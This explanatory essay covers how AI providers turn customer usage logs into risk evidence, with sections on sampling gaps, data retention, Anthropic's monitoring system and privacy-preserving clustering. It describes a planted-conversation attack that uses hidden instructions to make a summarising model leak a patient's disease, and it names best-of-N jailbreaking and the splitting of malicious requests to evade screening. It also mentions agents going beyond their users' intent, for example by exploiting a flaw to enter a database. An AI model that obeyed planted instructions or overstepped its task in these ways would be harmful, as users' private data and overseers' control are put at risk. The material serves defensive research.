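# What customer use of AI models reveals about risk

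## What a provider learns from its customers' use

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run large AI models and offer free or paid access to them. Most use leaves the company with a record of what the person typed, the model's answer, the tools the model called, the time, the account and sometimes a thumbs-down rating. Companies need these records for billing and for catching abuse. They also treat the records as evidence about risk, because they show what people do with a model, how often it behaves badly and, with some extra work, how its successor may behave.

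In November 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. Staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to count those words as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. A later model, GPT-5.4, used such words even more, and a second analysis found "goblin" mostly in answers to people who had picked a "Nerdy" personality in the settings. Those answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

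The model's habit of mentioning goblins had not lowered any test score. Complaints gave OpenAI a reason to investigate, but only by counting mentions in real traffic could it learn how common the habit was and among which users. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a habit of giving bad medical advice could develop gradually in the same way.

### Customers, end users and routes of access

The provider is the company that runs the model. The customer holds the account and may be a student, a hospital or a software firm. The end user is the person who asks the model for something, and the provider may never have dealt with that person. If a bank builds its help desk on a provider's model, the bank is the customer and the people with questions about their mortgages are the end users.

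Published figures often fail to distinguish developers from end users. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes in a footnote that "user" may mean either, depending on context. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 111 documents from six AI developers and found that some statements about "people and organizations" using a model actually concern firms building products with it.

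What a provider can see depends on how the model reaches the end user. In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the provider runs both the interface and the model, so it handles whole conversations and can link them to an account over months. Its researchers may work with less. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to improve models with their data.

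A company subscription gives employees much the same app under their employer's contract. The provider still processes the text, but the employer has some control over how long the provider keeps it. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes an OpenAI policy that lets the customer's administrators control retention.

A provider sees less through its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. It receives the text of each request and knows which account pays for it, but it does not see the product that sent it, and it cannot tell one end user from another unless the customer passes that information on. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and the labels that automatic classifiers attach to them. Some business customers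 obtain zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs. OpenAI does not offer this on its consumer plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Two further routes put another company between the provider and the customer. Cloud resellers such as Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's model Claude alongside their other computing services. The reseller holds the account, and Anthropic learns what the reseller passes on. Balayn and colleagues criticize an Anthropic report for describing how developers use Claude in general when its data came only from Anthropic's own interface. A routing service such as OpenRouter takes requests from many customers and forwards each to one of many models. The provider gets the text but may see only the router's name as the sender. The router can observe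 how one customer divides work among rival models. None of the 111 industry documents had that information, because each described how people used a single system.

### Prevalence and observational evidence

The basic measure in this kind of research is prevalence, the share of messages, conversations or users in which something occurs. The choice of unit can greatly change the result. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and also asked them what they used it for. Medical advice was named by 45% of them, but health was the topic of only about 10% of the conversations. Both figures can be right, because someone who asks about a rash in January and about spreadsheets for the rest of the year counts fully toward the first figure and barely toward the second.

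A reader also learns little from a change in prevalence without knowing the starting level. After a 175% increase, the word appears 2.75 times as often as before, whether it began in one answer in a hundred or one in a million.

Usage data are observational. The provider records what happens, whereas in an experiment researchers change one thing on purpose and compare the results. Such data can show that two things occur together without showing why. The model mentioned goblins more often with the Nerdy personality, but people who choose a nerdy chatbot might talk more about fantasy games. To find the cause, OpenAI had to examine the model's training, which pushes the model to raise a score called a reward. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with creature words over other answers to the same problem. The habit had then spread to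 answers without the Nerdy setting.

### What the other kinds of evidence can answer

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, measure what a model can do. They are available before release and test every model on the same tasks, which ordinary use never does. But they can mislead people who treat them as a guide to use. A model may excel at mathematics although few of its users bring it mathematical problems. Balayn and colleagues argue that if real tasks look very different from benchmark tasks, the scores are of little help in predicting how well the model will do those tasks or what harms may follow. They also found that the industry documents covered potential use far more than actual use. For questions about what people do with a system, why and how, average coverage was 80% for potential use and 39% for actual use.

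By 2022, OpenAI had similarly found from practice that existing benchmark datasets often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some tested one narrow thing, such as bias about occupations. Others used multiple-choice questions, although the danger lay in what the model wrote freely. Still others used prompts in a style that real customers seldom use. Several benchmark makers have taken their prompts from real conversations instead, but this helps only to the extent that those conversations resemble the use being assessed.

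In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They can show that a failure is possible and how much effort it takes to produce, but their success rate doesn't estimate how often customers will encounter it. Red teaming is still better than sampling customer conversations for finding rare and severe failures. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a case.

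Surveys can cover what logs leave out, including people who do not use AI at all. A log can show how a person worked with a model, but researchers usually have to ask to learn why. Researchers who rely on logs alone tend to guess. For example, Balayn and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that 33% of conversations with its coding tool served start-ups, although the data did not include the size of anyone's employer. But Karnam and colleagues point out that survey respondents under-report what embarrasses them. Their own study combines both kinds of evidence for 300 paid volunteers, all regular users, who used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their history and then donated it.

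Incident reports start from a harm that somebody noticed, and they can include consequences that a chat log normally doesn't, such as a lost job or a hospital stay. But they don't show how common the harm is, because ten reports may come from a thousand uses or a billion. Usage data can supply the total number of uses, though they often miss the harm. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, the macro removed entire rows, and the user came back to report that all the data had gone. If the user had left without reporting the loss, the log would show only an ordinary request and a plausible answer.

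### From OpenAI's API to public datasets

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, its researchers had spent two years studying the risk of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. They built their rules and detection systems around the misuse they expected, which was misleading political content from the language model GPT-3 and, later, malware from the coding model Codex. In March 2022 OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

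OpenAI had based some of its safeguards on a mistaken view of the threat. It capped the length of the model's output because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. The company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading material written elsewhere could be the greater risk.

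OpenAI's 2022 account is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI gave examples without counts for each type and could list only the actors it had caught. A medical spammer is presumably easier to catch than a careful political operator, whose requests may look like those of any marketing agency. The account therefore shows that unexpected misuse was common enough to notice, but it doesn't show how rare the expected misuse was.

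Researchers outside the companies had little to study until public collections of conversations appeared. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose and shared through a browser extension. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration page for the Vicuna chatbot and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models and up to 210,000 internet addresses.

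Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, a dataset used in a good deal of later research, by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them collect the conversations anonymously. The chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the project gathered a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. Each conversation came with a rough location and a scrambled internet address. Researchers who want to follow one person have to use that address in place of an account. A later version holds about 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025.

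That offer affected who came and what they typed. People who know that strangers will read their words may keep their medical history and their employer's contracts to themselves. The conversations were also mostly short. In a sample of about 100,000, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that about 67% had two user messages or fewer and 3% contained only a greeting. Hardly any involved agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Even WildChat's most persistent users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, against 6.0 in the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also found an unusual cluster of conversations devoted to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

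WildChat probably records heavy users of AI rather than casual ones, although its exchanges are short and self-contained. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest ones. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, creative writing for 21.6% and 3.5%, and travel for 0.6% and 3.2%. Copilot is not a neutral baseline, since it belongs to a search engine and simple look-ups made up 62.4% of its tasks at the start of the study. From late 2024, WildChat also contains large numbers of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, which seem to have been sent by software.

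The companies could see more of this use, and in 2024 they began to publish findings from it. Hicke and Tomlinson cite a study of generative search engines from that year by Suri and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft. In December, Anthropic published *Clio* (2024), which describes a system in which a model summarises and groups conversations so that analysts see only the groups. Anthropic applied it to a million conversations from the free and paid versions of its consumer app, and more than 10% of them were about developing web and mobile applications. The company also ran Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, excluding some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

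## Which use is recorded and which is missing

Anthropic left zero-retention customers out of its safety runs, and the data on AI use has many other gaps. Some use never reaches a company that could record it. Other conversations reach the provider, but it deletes them, has promised not to study them, or lacks the software to process them. A published rate describes only the conversations that remain, and the rate among the missing ones may be different.

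### From all use to a sample

Open-weight models leave a gap of unknown size in the record of AI use. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A hospital that runs Alibaba's Qwen model on its own servers leaves no record with Alibaba. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens (pieces of words) passing through the routing service OpenRouter by late 2025. Nobody can convert that figure into a share of all AI use, because neither the hospital's requests nor those typed into the ChatGPT app pass through OpenRouter. The researchers call the platform a representative view of large-scale use, which seems overstated, because the service mainly suits people who want to switch between models.

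Cloud resale removes another part of the record, and how much it removes depends on the contract. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the services on which Anthropic is the "data processor", the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon is the processor. On Google Cloud, the processor is whichever of Google or Anthropic manages the service, so two firms can buy the same model through Google and have their records held by different companies.

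Anthropic keeps some data even from customers with zero data retention. Under the arrangement it now calls Legacy ZDR, it may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Some functions require storage, so Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from running code for up to 30. The remaining content is a poor sample of how these customers use the models, because it comes only from flagged conversations and from work that needed one of those functions.

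Consumers can also remove themselves from the data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in full OpenAI's method for replaying past conversations with an unreleased model. The researchers excluded people who had opted out and Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode that keeps conversations out of the user's history. They also excluded the company's own employees and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex, except in one experiment on agents. They left out conversations with file attachments because their software could not yet process them, so someone who types in blood test results may stay in the data, while someone who uploads a PDF of them does not. About 1.3 million conversations remained, and the researchers rightly say that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

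Regional data rules can exclude much of a continent's use from a study. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers M365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. It excludes educational institutions and data that fall under the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within Europe. It also covers only the chat. A request to summarize an email thread can enter the sample if an employee pastes the thread into the chat, but not if the employee uses Copilot's controls inside Outlook.

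Rare uses may disappear at the last step. Counts and colleagues sorted conversations by a US government list of 332 work activities. To avoid reporting false detections, they dropped any activity with a share below 0.05%, which left 169 in their main dataset. This cutoff is sensible for a study of office work, but in a study of risk it could remove the most important cases. An activity with a share of one in 3,000 would still appear hundreds of times a week in a product with millions of weekly users.

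OpenAI also publishes Signals, a series of statistics on ChatGPT use that now extends to September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*, an early edition classified 100,000 consumer messages a month, all from accounts with a declared age of 18 or over. The table lists the exclusions in Signals beside those in the other studies, including Anthropic's Clio.

| Study | Traffic it draws on | What it leaves out |
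|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5-series Thinking models, August 2025 to March 2026 | Opted-out users, Temporary Chats, employees, Enterprise, API, Codex, conversations with file attachments |
| Signals, OpenAI | Messages on consumer ChatGPT plans | Codex, enterprise and education products, under-18s, opted-out users, deleted content |
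| Clio, Anthropic | Free and paid consumer app; part of the API traffic for safety work | API traffic in the main sample; in the safety work, some accounts, including trusted organisations with zero retention |
| M365 Copilot, Counts and colleagues | Copilot Chat, free and paid, mostly for work | EU Data Boundary data, educational institutions, use inside documents and email, groups below five users from five customers |
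| OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues | Metadata on billions of requests; topics from about 0.25% of prompts | Use outside the platform, all text; for topics, users who did not opt in and everything after a prompt's first 1,000 characters |

OpenRouter's data on volume is more complete than its data on subject matter. Aubakirova and colleagues could measure volume from the metadata of every request, such as its time, model and token count. To study subject matter, they relied on labels for a small sample of prompts from users who had accepted a discount in return for sharing data. A firm with confidential work would presumably pay the full price, so its prompts would be missing from that sample. The classifier also saw only the opening of each prompt, so it could mislabel a long prompt whose purpose became clear only later.

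Business use is the most obvious gap in the consumer datasets. OpenAI acknowledges that Signals understates workplace and educational use for this reason. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with a figure of 27% they cite for ChatGPT. Data from either product would reveal little about how a model behaves when another company's software calls it thousands of times a day.

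### How far the missing part can move a rate

Suppose a provider can study 60% of its messages and finds some misbehaviour in 0.1% of them. It cannot examine the other 40%, but it has grounds to believe that the rate there is at most 1%. The overall rate is the average of the two parts, weighted by their size:

overall rate = 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × (rate in the unobserved part)

If the unobserved 40% of messages contain no misbehaviour, the overall rate is 0.06%. If 1% of them show it, the overall rate is 0.06% + 0.40% = 0.46%. That is a range of 600 to 4,600 messages per million. A bigger sample from the observed 60% would make the 0.1% figure more precise, but it would not narrow the gap of 0.4 percentage points between the two overall rates.

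If the provider could observe 90% of messages, with the same rates, the range would shrink to between 0.09% and 0.19%. The assumed ceiling of 1% matters even more than coverage. Without it, the original range would extend to 40.06%, which is too wide to base a decision on. A provider might defend a ceiling with the classifier results it keeps after deleting the text, or with a study of similar customers who allow retention. The first approach assumes that the classifier works equally well on the hidden traffic, and the second assumes that the customers are similar. The provider can't fully check either assumption.

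The unobserved part doesn't have to be very different from the observed part to matter. If the misbehaviour were 3.5 times as common there, the overall rate would be 0.2%, twice the published figure.

It is hard to say in general whether the missing use is riskier than the recorded use. Organisations have to ask Anthropic's sales team for zero retention, which probably keeps out casual abusers, though a stolen account at such an organisation would be attractive to an attacker. People who use Temporary Chats may value their privacy, or they may be asking about something they wouldn't want anyone to find. A criminal who knows that providers keep records has a good reason to run an open-weight model at home.

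### Why misuse detection needs stored conversations

Providers check zero-retention traffic for misuse. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the older safeguards screen each request separately. This catches someone who openly asks for malware, but works less well against someone who splits the job into requests that each look harmless.

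Axios quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters, in which a person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder technique called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. The repetition is obvious to anyone who has kept the earlier attempts. Pogorelec also cites an attack on about 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned work to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

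For this reason, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to accept 30 days of data retention. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept. Anthropic promised that by default no employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open it in controlled circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log would record each access.

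In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and in August 2026 it was already testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. The stored data stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal.

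### The customers' case for confidentiality

Many businesses had serious reasons to refuse retention. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a drug maker's may contain reports of side effects. Strict rules often govern who may see such material, and reviewers at an AI company normally lack the training and clearance that the businesses' own staff have. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* records these objections from consultations with more than 100 customers. A company that lets another vendor store its data may also have to notify all its customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing.

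The patient or client whose secrets appear in a prompt usually has no contract with the AI provider and may not know that the provider is involved. Even if the provider has good intentions, each additional copy of the text is one that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. It also says that storing proprietary data violates the EU's data protection regulation, which is too sweeping because the regulation allows a company to use an outside processor under certain conditions. But the work of meeting those conditions can be almost as much of a barrier as a ban. Mandatory retention could also backfire if it drove such firms to run open-weight models privately, where no provider would see even individual requests.

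### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which is meant to let it monitor use over time without getting a copy of the data. Prompts and responses go into the customer's own cloud storage account. The customer can hold the encryption keys, set the access rules and log every access. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic across sessions and accounts.

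Anthropic says the monitoring targets attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen or leaked customer credentials. According to Pogorelec, it can also detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database. When it detects a worrying pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team retrieves. The alert contains no prompts or responses. Neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's employees can read the conversations, and Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on them.

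Wells Fargo said in the announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the queue of alerts themselves. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage.

Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS to eligible customers on 23 November 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). Customers can use EFS directly with Anthropic or through Amazon and Google, and Pogorelec lists support for Microsoft's Foundry platform as still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards. Batch processing and Anthropic's hosted agent service do not run under EFS, according to Anthropic's documentation.

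Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. For those customers, it gave up, at least temporarily, the stored record it had described in August as essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. The 30-day retention rule still applies, despite CX Today's headline. It also covers the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and organisations outside EFS need Anthropic's express permission to be exempt.

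EFS helps detect attacks more than it helps researchers study risk. Anthropic's researchers cannot read a random sample of the conversations to find out what the monitoring missed. Abdullahi says the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, so Anthropic depends on these reports to learn which alerts were false alarms. A customer might be slow to report that one of its own employees was responsible for an attack. Less dramatic failures may never produce an alert. For example, a system that looks for cyberattacks and stolen passwords would be unlikely to flag a hospital chatbot that began to give slightly worse medical advice.

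## How conversations become statistics without being read

Even when a provider keeps the text of conversations, it has far more than its staff could read, and much of it is private. Providers therefore use a model to read it. The best documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### One conversation through Anthropic Insights

Suppose Marta, who runs a bakery in a small Belgian town, asks Claude to help her write to her landlord. She gives his name and the address of the shop, and explains that the rent will be late because she is having treatment for breast cancer. Claude gives ten answers before she is happy with the letter.

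Marta's conversation first has to enter the sample. To tally the topics of a million conversations, Anthropic drew conversations at random, so each had the same chance of being chosen. To compare languages, it drew Claude's answers at random, then kept one per conversation. Under the second method, Marta's conversation, which contains ten answers, is about ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single answer.

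Claude then reads the whole conversation and answers a list of questions about it, called facets. One facet is the user's overall request. Claude is prompted to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details. For Marta the answer might be "to write a letter asking a landlord for more time to pay rent during medical treatment". Other facets include the language and a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning the conversation is. Ordinary software counts the turns.

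Next, a small language model converts the summary of her request into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, but in 768 dimensions instead of two. Texts with similar meanings get nearby positions, so Marta's summary would be close to one about postponing a payment to a property owner, even though the two share few words.

An algorithm called k-means sorts these points into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every summary to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average position of its summaries. Some summaries are now closer to a different centre, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic does not publish k, because someone running many fake accounts could use it to work out how much traffic they could send without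 forming a cluster of their own.

A larger Claude model compares 50 summaries from inside each cluster with the 50 nearest ones from outside, then names the cluster for what sets it apart. Marta's conversation might end up in "Write letters to landlords about rent and repairs", with no mention of her illness. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both limits because one person can have hundreds of conversations. Another model, the privacy auditor, scores each remaining description from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that could identify a person or a specific organisation.

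A large study can still leave thousands of clusters, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. Anthropic's cost estimate for 100,000 conversations assumed 1,000 small clusters, 100 broader ones and 10 at the top. The run would have cost about $49 at 2024 prices, including $45 for reading the conversations and answering the facets.

Marta gets these protections only when Anthropic uses the system for research. For safety investigations, the company runs a version without the minimum sizes or the privacy auditor, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

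### How Anthropic tested the system

To test whether the clusters reflect what people talk about, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. The system put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as drug manufacturing. Anthropic thinks Claude's evasiveness about such material explains part of the drop, and that it also made the test conversations worse.

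This test was easier than the real task. The researchers supplied the 20 correct topics, and the system only had to sort its own small clusters into them. With real data, it also has to devise the broad categories. Each artificial conversation also began from a single topic, whereas Anthropic estimates that about 10% of real conversations on its consumer app span several topics. The system still assigns each of those to one cluster.

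Staff also checked real data by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Half of the summaries were of conversations that safety systems had flagged, and these were slightly more accurate than the rest. Long conversations with several requests caused most of the errors. Staff also found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

These accuracy figures don't cover judgements about how the model behaved or how the user felt. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite them for such findings. The 94% figure therefore doesn't support a claim that Claude flattered users in some share of conversations. The 2024 researchers came closest to testing such judgements when they compared Claude's 1-to-5 ratings of how concerning conversations were with human reviewers' ratings. The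 rank correlation was 0.84, which shows strong agreement about which conversations were more concerning but doesn't show that any given score was right.

Even for topics, the size of a cluster is an unreliable measure of prevalence, because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using clusters to learn what each category contains.

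### OpenAI's fixed categories

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used fixed categories from the start. After software had removed identifying details, a model labeled each message with five classifiers, each with up to 333 possible labels. They covered whether the message was for work, which of 24 topics it fell under, the user's intent, the user's apparent satisfaction and any matching work activity.

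The researchers counted individual messages, so Marta's letter would count about ten times. Whole conversations offer more context, but some people keep one conversation going indefinitely and jump from recipes to tax. A single message such as "make it more polite" may reveal almost nothing about the task. As a compromise, the researchers labelled one message at a time but let the model see up to ten earlier ones.

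Fixed categories make it possible to compare one month with the next, but they can't reveal a use that nobody thought to list. If people began using ChatGPT for a new kind of rental fraud, their messages might be counted as text editing. Clustering could put the fraud in its own group if enough accounts were involved.

To check the classifiers without reading ChatGPT users' messages, the researchers compared the classifiers' labels with human labels on conversations from WildChat. The blog Thoughtful Technologist, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, objects that they used only 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed. A category that makes up 2% of conversations would have about three examples in such a sample, too few to estimate how often the classifier misses it. Where people disagree about the right label, a high score for the classifier may only mean that it agrees with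 one of them.

To compare use across occupations, the researchers also had to link messages to employment data. They did this in a "data clean room", a secure environment that prevented them from accessing individual records. According to the United Nations University article *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, they could run only pre-approved queries and got results only for groups of at least 100 users. They could learn which work activities were common among salespeople, for example, but not what any one salesperson had asked. Some cells in their table of occupations are blank because they covered too few people.

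### What the output can still reveal

Anthropic used its privacy auditor to measure how much private information remained after each step in a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. After the summary step, the share fell to about 1.5%, and the auditor flagged none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

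That result depends on what the auditor looks for. Its instructions give a discussion of severe suicidal thoughts as an example of fully private text, because the discussion contains no identifying details. This makes sense if the reader knows nothing about the people in the data. But Marta's neighbour may already know that a local baker is behind with the rent, and could learn why from a description that looks general to the auditor.

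Anthropic's threat model, which sets out the attacks the system should withstand, borrows the "motivated intruder" from the UK's data protection regulator. This is a competent person who uses any public source to identify someone. Anthropic assumes that this person also has the best AI models and knows how the system works. An attack succeeds if it links a person to their use of Claude, reveals a sensitive fact about them, exposes a small group or discloses an organisation's secret plans. Narrowing a cluster of conversations about ending a relationship to twenty real people could be enough, but doing the same for a cluster about swimming would matter much less.

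Some leaks don't count as harms in themselves under this model. For example, if a table covers 100 conversations and reports 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, a reader can work out that the remaining conversation had high frustration. Anthropic objects only if this inference leads to one of the listed harms.

In 2026 Anthropic gave the threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with the clusters it was about to publish from a pilot with outside researchers. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and could not reidentify any user or find a violation. It linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to substantially raise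 the minimum number of users per cluster.

The audit is decent evidence that the published clusters are hard to exploit. The Imperial team received finished clusters, so it couldn't test an attacker who interferes before the clusters are finished.

### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested that kind of attacker on their own copy of Clio, which they could build because Anthropic had published Clio's prompts. They added invented medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew one patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease.

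If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations about a patient with the same age, gender and symptom as the victim. Their embeddings lie close to the victim's, so k-means may group them together. Each planted conversation contains hidden instructions for the model that writes the cluster description to include the disease. The system drops the cluster if it contains only the 49 planted conversations, but if the victim's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and its description appears, including the disease.

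The summary step should have removed such details, but Claude 3 Haiku left the disease in 49 of the 100 invented patients' summaries and the age in 22. In a version of Clio running on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attack could extract the medical history from up to 65% of conversations with near certainty, which is the paper's headline result. With Claude models the figure was 17%, and every answer was correct. A model that guessed the disease from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of patients, but it couldn't identify which guesses were right.

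The attack became much less effective as the data grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on 26% of patients when the dataset had 1,000 conversations, 8% when it had 10,000 and 2% when it had 100,000. Across all the models tested, the privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters that revealed the disease. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, reasoning that an age, a gender and a common illness do not identify anyone.

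In its threat model, Anthropic says that an attacker could plant conversations, but that the effort would be far out of proportion to the reward. The company publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help design studies, and that these researchers or their acquaintances could know in advance.

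Random sampling is probably the best defence. If a study draws one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample. The victim's conversation still has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being drawn, so an attack on a particular person would nearly always fail. Higher minimums help less than one might expect because the attacker's own accounts count toward them, but each extra account costs money and may attract attention.

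In *Research highlight* (2026), Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, criticises Anthropic for calling the design privacy-preserving without thoroughly analysing possible attackers. He concedes that Clio might not need a stronger guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic did not share the data publicly. He wrote this in March, and in August Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot.

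OpenAI's fixed labels are less exposed to this attack because no model writes a free-text description that could include a disease. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could still use fake accounts to bring a small group up to the 100-user minimum, then subtract the fake accounts' known contribution, but they have not carried this out.

### What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

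Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result, whatever the attacker knows or plants. Imagine running the same analysis twice, once with Marta's conversation and once without it. Random noise makes the result vary from run to run. For every possible result, the method has to satisfy

probability with Marta's conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

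and the same inequality with the two cases swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose a description mentioning breast cancer would appear with probability 0.1% without Marta's conversation. Ignoring δ, her conversation could raise that to at most about 0.27% if ε is 1, but to 15% if ε is 5. At an ε of 7 or more, the formula would allow the description to appear every time.

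*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that is similar to Clio and has this guarantee. The system adds noise when it calculates the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. For each conversation in a sample from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword totals, and a second model writes the cluster's description from the top keywords alone. Because the second model never receives a conversation or a summary of one, an instruction planted in a conversation cannot reach it.

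The system loses some detail. Liu and colleagues ran it on LMSYS-Chat-1M and checked how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio it also found. The table gives the total ε for each setting, which includes an ε of 1 for choosing the keywords.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics also found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% |
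| High | 5 | 7.8% |

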